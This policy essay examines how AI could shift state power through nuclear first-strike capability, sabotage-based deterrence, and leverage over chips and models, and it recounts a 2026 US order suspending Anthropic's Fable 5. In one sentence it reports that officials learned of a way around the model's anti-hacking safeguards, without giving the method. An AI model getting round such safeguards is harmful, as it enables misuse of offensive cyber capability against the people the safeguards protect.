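*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024) criticises both sides for counting cases in which nuclear weapons played no part. It finds ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an open or implied nuclear threat. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat that brought China back to border talks in 1969. Three successes out of ten are too few to show whether nuclear threats work better or worse than non-nuclear ones.

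Their explanation is more useful for thinking about AI. As with wars, the governments that most fear a rival's known weapons give way before a crisis starts, so arsenal size doesn't predict who wins the crises that do occur. Japan was different because it had gone to war without knowing the atomic bomb was possible. A government that suddenly revealed a new AI-designed weapon might have similar leverage, because its rival wouldn't have taken the weapon into account. A lead that rivals had watched for years should give it much less leverage.

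### How AI could weaken deterrence

Coercion becomes much easier if the target can't strike back. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computers were already making nuclear weapons easier to destroy. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017, mainly because the missiles had become more accurate. Radar satellites and drones were also making it harder to hide truck-mounted missiles.

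AI could help an attacker in several ways:

- It could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and undersea drones to follow submarines.
- It could search every new satellite image for mobile launchers and predict where they would go next.
- It could find flaws in the systems that carry a launch order, so that surviving weapons never received it.
- It could help missile defences tell real warheads from decoys, and help factories build many more interceptors.

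Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do all this and to make other attacks possible, such as swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from inside the enemy's country. These methods would reinforce one another, since a missile defence that couldn't stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

### How good a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

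0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. On average, two warheads would survive. The next table gives the chance of destroying everything for other numbers.

| Warheads | 95% chance for each | 99% for each | 99.9% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |
| 600 | practically zero | 0.2% | 55% |

A larger arsenal can offset a lot of progress in finding and hitting targets. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, that growth would cut its chance of destroying all of them from about 13% to 0.2%.

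The calculation unrealistically assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. The attacker benefits when several of the defender's weapons share a weakness. If the 200 warheads sit on 20 submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the chance of destroying them all is 82%. An average of two warheads still survive, but warheads are now lost or survive in groups of ten. In the extreme case, a single cyber attack with a 99% chance of blocking every launch order would have a 99% chance of complete success.

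Destroying one weapon can also make the others harder to destroy, which helps the defender. This happens if the first explosion warns the remaining crews to move or fire. An attacker that always missed exactly two of 200 warheads would destroy 99% of them, but never all of them.

A single problem can also make all the attacker's weapons fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker's satellite network breaks down or news of the attack leaks, and that either would ruin the plan. Then the chance of complete success is at most 90%, even with perfect weapons.

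If missile defence stops 80% of the surviving warheads, each of the original 200 has only a 0.2% chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises from 13% to 67%. That still leaves a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. A government might accept those odds if it thought war was coming anyway, but it would be unlikely to accept them to win a trade dispute.

### Fearon's reply

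Fearon argues that even a state with AGI couldn't escape this problem. To disarm a rival, it would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would all have to work as intended. AGI would still need hardware, and replacing the people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail.

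Nobody could realistically test a plan for a first strike. The strike would happen once, against an enemy who has never been attacked in that way, so the attacker couldn't improve the plan through daily use, as happens with an air traffic system. AGI could run better simulations, but its owner would have no good way to check whether they were right.

An attacker facing 200 warheads would have a 13% chance of destroying them all if the chance of destroying each one were 99%, and an 82% chance if it were 99.9%. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure.

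Fearon's third argument is that the defender can respond, often more cheaply than the attacker can improve, and without having AGI itself.

| What AI might do | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Make submarines visible in the ocean | Decoys, or submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal |
| Track mobile launchers | Decoys, and routes chosen at random |
| Break into command systems | Cutting them off from outside networks, and paper tables of random codes |
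| Shoot down missiles | Missiles that change course unpredictably, and many decoys |
| Provide a nearly perfect missile defence | Nuclear torpedoes, or small bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance |

Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was concerned about American missile defences. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining the sensor data needed for a first strike may be beyond any computer. A computer also can't predict something it has no information about, such as a coin toss made in a closed room, however intelligent it is.

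Fearon also argues that if people can answer every countermeasure by imagining that a superintelligence has another ability, such as controlling the minds of enemy officers, then no defence is possible and policy cannot be discussed sensibly. He grants that effective mind control would end nuclear deterrence, but adds that racing to get it first would then make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

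Fearon's reply is convincing about a planned attack on Russia or China, but it is weaker on timing, because a navy takes years to build submarines and a government can't fix a flaw in its command system that it doesn't know about. Fearon thinks a cyber attack on command systems would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would need to follow it with bombs or a change of government. But a few hours of disruption might be enough. His argument also doesn't cover countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, which an AI leader could still dominate.

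Some countermeasures are dangerous too. A missile that needs no contact after launch is harder to hack but harder to stop if someone fires it by mistake, and a smuggled bomb might fall into the wrong hands. Fearon concedes that AI could drive a costly arms race. He thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first.

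### When fear is enough

A weapon can change what other governments do even if it never works. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against Soviet missiles, partly from space. The United States never built the system, but at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the research to the laboratory. By Dahl's definition, that would have counted as power even though the technology didn't exist.

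A rival can also react with force. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if those fail, perhaps with missile strikes on its data centres. Because every government knows this could happen, none should make such a bid. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers already deter each other in this way.

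Mutual assured destruction requires a government to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction requires it to strike first, at a project that may or may not be close to superintelligence. How close a project is can be hard to judge even from inside the laboratory. A government that waits for proof could act too late, but striking early could start a war over an ordinary training run.

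It isn't clear that sabotage would work for long, either. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere or what the researchers know. The threat of attack also encourages governments to hide and spread out their data centres, which makes it harder for rivals to tell what they are doing.

States have attacked nuclear programmes before, but usually when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but never did. The United States and China can now each destroy an attacker's cities, so a threat to launch missiles at data centres in either country is hard to believe. Secret cyber sabotage is a much more believable threat, but its secrecy makes it a poor public warning to other states.

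As Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A simple calculation shows how much a change in belief can matter. A government gains from a preventive attack if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability it gives to a rival's gaining a decisive lead, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss it expects from such a lead, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. With p at 10% and s at 50%, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the cost. If an alarming intelligence report raised p to 60%, a loss just over three times the cost would be enough. The rival's AI might be no better than before.

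Mueller's three ways to prevent an attack each change part of this calculation. A government can protect its AI industry, which lowers s. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises C. Or it can reassure its rival, for instance by sharing technology, which lowers p or L. None is easy. AI development has many weak points, from power lines to individual researchers, and defending only some of them may achieve little. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. If a government has almost nothing to lose from sabotage, it might try it even with a small chance of success.

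Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and concentrate on using them. In that case they would have good reason not to attack American data centres.

### Sabotage, resilience or restraint

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researcher Root (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. Repeated play also makes it worse, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes growing dangers that both countries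 share, such as misuse of AI or losing control of it. Results like these depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and nobody knows the real ones.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons quickly. The idea comes from the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike made it less urgent to shoot first. A country prepared in this way would have less to fear from coming second in AI, so it would have less reason to attack a rival that was ahead.

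Michael Mazarr, who helped write a RAND assessment of the sabotage proposal, also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war. In his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint and assurances as well. Restraint would require each side to trust that the other wasn't secretly racing ahead, but a country can make itself more resilient without anyone's agreement.

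The August 2026 report from CNAS recommends that the United States put AGI on the agenda of its diplomacy with China. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and running an exercise in which officials work out how, and at what point, they might try to halt Chinese work on AGI. Each recommendation could make sense alone, but a Chinese official who read about the exercise might reasonably raise his estimate of p. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

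Those officials will have trouble knowing how advanced the other side's AI is. In September 1949, an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb five days after the test. An AI breakthrough in a data centre leaves no such trace. CNAS wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and watch for important performance thresholds, but it warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment.

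## What leverage would control of models and chips give over other states?

A country that leads in AI can put pressure on others without attacking them, by threatening to withhold the chips, computing power or models they rely on. The United States and China have both used controls of this kind since 2022, with very uneven results.

### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to worldwide networks, which tend to become very unequal because newcomers join wherever most others already are. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank that became Citibank. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.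 Nobody designed it as a tool of coercion, but few banks can now do international business without it.

A state with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both in finance, but that on the internet the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

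Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage within "a contained system". Containment matters because a target that can easily leave the network is hard to coerce. For the same reason, the theory doesn't apply to ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

Several parts of the AI supply chain could give a state leverage over others. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them with Dutch machines. American law also applies to the foreign firms because they use American technology. In cloud computing, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Segal. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, but a chip keeps working for years after it is delivered.

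A closed model is also a hub, because every question goes through the developer's servers. The developer can refuse to answer and can keep records. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and American courts can order companies to hand over data they hold. Developers of open-weight models have neither power. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

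### When a threat should work

For a threat to withhold something to work, losing it must hurt, substitutes must be scarce, and the target must have no equally painful reply. The first two conditions fit into a simple formula. If a cut-off costs the target h a month, a replacement takes t months to arrive, and giving in would cost V, the target should give in when

h × t > V

Suppose a cut-off costs a country $2 billion a month and meeting the demand would cost it $10 billion. If a replacement takes 18 months, holding out costs $36 billion and the country should concede. If the country can download a decent substitute within a month, holding out costs $2 billion and it should refuse.

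If the threatened state can respond effectively, the state making the threat may back down first, even when h and t are large. Threats also tend to become less effective with use, because each one gives every dependent country a reason to find a replacement sooner, which lowers t for the next threat.

### American chips and Chinese magnets

When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, China depended heavily on both. Washington was trying to preserve its lead rather than bargain. It named no concession that would end the controls, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls have worked to some extent as denial, because they have kept China short of compute. But they gave Washington little power over Beijing in Dahl's sense, since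 China's policies moved the other way. China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a new state chip fund in 2024. It also began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and later banned their sale to the United States.

A country that sells chips to a rival has leverage, because the rival depends on the supply and the seller can threaten to stop it. Once the seller stops, it has used that threat, and the rival starts building its own chips. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that US export controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and describes a shift in Washington towards exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world.

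The United States depends on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Donald Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago car factory because it lacked magnets. The United States had imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of its GDP, so no index based on the size of economies would have shown this weakness.

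China won substantial concessions by easing the supply of magnets. In May the two governments agreed a truce that cut American tariffs from 145% to 30%, though falling markets and the prospect of empty shops also pushed Trump towards it. Early in July Washington lifted new restrictions on chip-design software. Later that month it again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the agreement over magnets. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

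That October China went further and required licences even for foreign-made products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. This copied American chip rules, which also apply to goods made abroad, and Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* treats it as a clear case of turning dependence into leverage. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut tariffs by ten percentage points and also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

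So China stopped American controls from spreading and loosened them a little, but it didn't get the best chips. All three conditions explain this result. Losing magnets hurt the United States at once and new refineries take years to build, but it could retaliate by withholding software and engines and imposing tariffs. It also began to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine. CFR notes that Nvidia relies on Chinese minerals, so each country's position in AI hardware partly depends on the other's.

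### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

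The reason for the order is still disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and that the order continued an older quarrel with the Pentagon.

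The episode shows that the United States now has a legal means of cutting off access to a model, the kind of institution that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet. Froman compares this power to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. Foreign users depended on an American company, but Washington demanded nothing from their governments, so the episode doesn't show whether such a demand would succeed.

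That comparison overstates the strength of the American position. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that the cut-off did Europe little short-term harm because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a comparable model, stayed available, open-weight models were only months behind, and European governments hadn't yet built American models deeply into their administration. In the formula, h was small and t was close to zero for most users. Cyber defence was the main exception, because defenders want to find weaknesses before attackers with the best models do.

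Washington could have put more pressure on other states by including every American developer in the order, but this would have hurt its own industry far more. American companies would have lost foreign sales, and their foreign researchers would have been barred from the models they build. AI Frontiers compared keeping even the narrower order to telling Anthropic to stop developing new models.

The order changed what other governments said they wanted. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in Britain, France, Finland and Germany calling for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

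### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use models through websites, apps and APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

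Foreign companies that run Chinese open-weight models, including American companies, are the obvious example of dependence on China. Beijing could withhold only future versions from them, and its draft export list would leave most of that trade open. Little has changed so far, except that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

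The exemption for online access could matter more than the restrictions. If Chinese developers kept their best models at home and sold access over the internet, foreign users' questions would pass through servers in China. Beijing could then watch those users and cut them off, which it cannot do when companies publish their weights.

### How often economic pressure works

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known record of economic sanctions. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. In their 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases (35%) were successes. In the 2007 edition, 34% of 204 cases were. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, and about 30% of the time or less when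 it was large.

Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, settled the matter | 18 |
| The target never conceded | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute or otherwise not a sanction for political ends | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

By Pape's count, sanctions succeeded in 4% of cases. Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape was asking whether sanctions work alone, while governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Pape's rate is therefore the relevant one for judging whether control of AI could replace military power, while the higher rate is a starting point for judging whether it would be a useful addition.

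*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr et al., 2020) covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 and shows that sanctions' success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. It measures success largely by official statements, in which governments may exaggerate their own success. Such lists of sanctions, like records of wars, miss the targets that gave in early, so they probably understate how much economic power achieves.

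The base rate covers all kinds of sanctions, and cutting off access to a chokepoint should work better than an ordinary import ban. Disconnecting Iran's banks from SWIFT in 2012 helped bring about the nuclear agreement of 2015. China's restrictions on magnet exports also did better than the average sanction, but that success depended on a quick shock and limited demands. Nothing in the record suggests that a great power would give up a core interest, such as China's claim to Taiwan, for access to better AI models.

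Control of models and chips may give a state more leverage over allies than over adversaries. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments aim sanctions mostly at adversaries but get more from allies, because an ally worries less that a concession will be used against it later. Chip controls fit this pattern. Under American pressure, the Dutch government began withholding ASML's most advanced machines from China in 2019, and the Netherlands and Japan both tightened their export rules in 2023. Shared worries about China also contributed to these decisions.

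### Can middle powers protect themselves?

According to official European figures cited by Nolan, the European Union relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Days before the Fable order, the European Commission published a ten-year plan for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software.

That averages $49 billion a year, and the Commission hasn't settled who will pay. Meta alone will invest $125 billion this year, according to AI Frontiers, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral, the French company closest to being a European frontier developer, was seeking $3.5 billion in June. Anthropic pays that much in under three months to rent one computing cluster from its competitor xAI. The plan's public purchasing rules are also mild, since only about 10% of cloud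 contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control.

Europe is therefore very unlikely to match the American frontier this way. Segal doubts that AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers, and thinks they might never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. But a country can resist pressure without matching the leader if it has a fallback good enough to make a cut-off bearable, such as an open-weight model running on domestic servers. Sandra Wachter of Oxford recommends smaller, more efficient models for similar reasons. Such a fallback is affordable, though it still requires foreign chips and a developer abroad that keeps publishing good models.

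Middle powers could also threaten to cut off supplies in return. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all part of the chip supply chain and could together stop the production of advanced chips. AI Frontiers urges such countries to act together. Using that threat against the United States would be hard, because the Dutch company ASML needs American components and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. The United States is also drawing several of them into Pax Silica, an alliance for building chip supply chains without China, which India joined in February.

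A cheaper option is to ensure that American companies would lose money from a cut-off. If they ran many of their models in European data centres and earned much of their income in Europe, they would lobby against restrictions. Governments could also negotiate guaranteed access, but Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that no such agreements yet exist among like-minded states.

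### Who holds the lead?

Private companies own the leading American models. Segal reports that American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Counting the companies' models as American power assumes that the government can direct them.

The June order is the best evidence that it can. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. RANE (2026) reports that two weeks later, under government pressure, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, though it objected to this as a long-term arrangement. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*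 calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, suggests that a government may not be able to make its own AI companies comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company refused a contract allowing "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The armed forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time, so the government was punishing a supplier it still relied on, and Anthropic had not agreed to its terms.

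The government's legal authority is also uncertain. Just Security argued that it couldn't lawfully impose a licensing system unless an existing statute or a new one from Congress authorized it. Its leverage also depends on researchers, whom export rules can't force to stay. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned that the June order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home.

Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, although companies' interests don't always match the state's. Chinese authorities have blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China but incorporated in Singapore. Beijing probably has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but it has fewer leading models to direct and can't recall the ones its companies have given away.

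In Brandt and Segal's survey, nearly 70% of respondents expected frontier developers to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state group. The question compared companies with groups such as charities and armed movements, not with governments. Still, Segal suggests that a company could cut a weaker state off from its models in a tax dispute, in which case the company would hold the leverage rather than any country.

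The American evidence suggests that Washington can block a company's exports more easily than it can make the company work for it. It can stop a model from going abroad within hours, so it makes sense to count the companies' models as American power when the threat is to deny other states access. Military and intelligence uses require the company's engineers and its consent, so for those the government can count only on what it owns, has bought or could realistically compel. While several American companies have similar models, one refusal does little damage, because the Pentagon can go to a competitor. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, the United States' measured lead would grow, but the government would have no replacement if that company refused.
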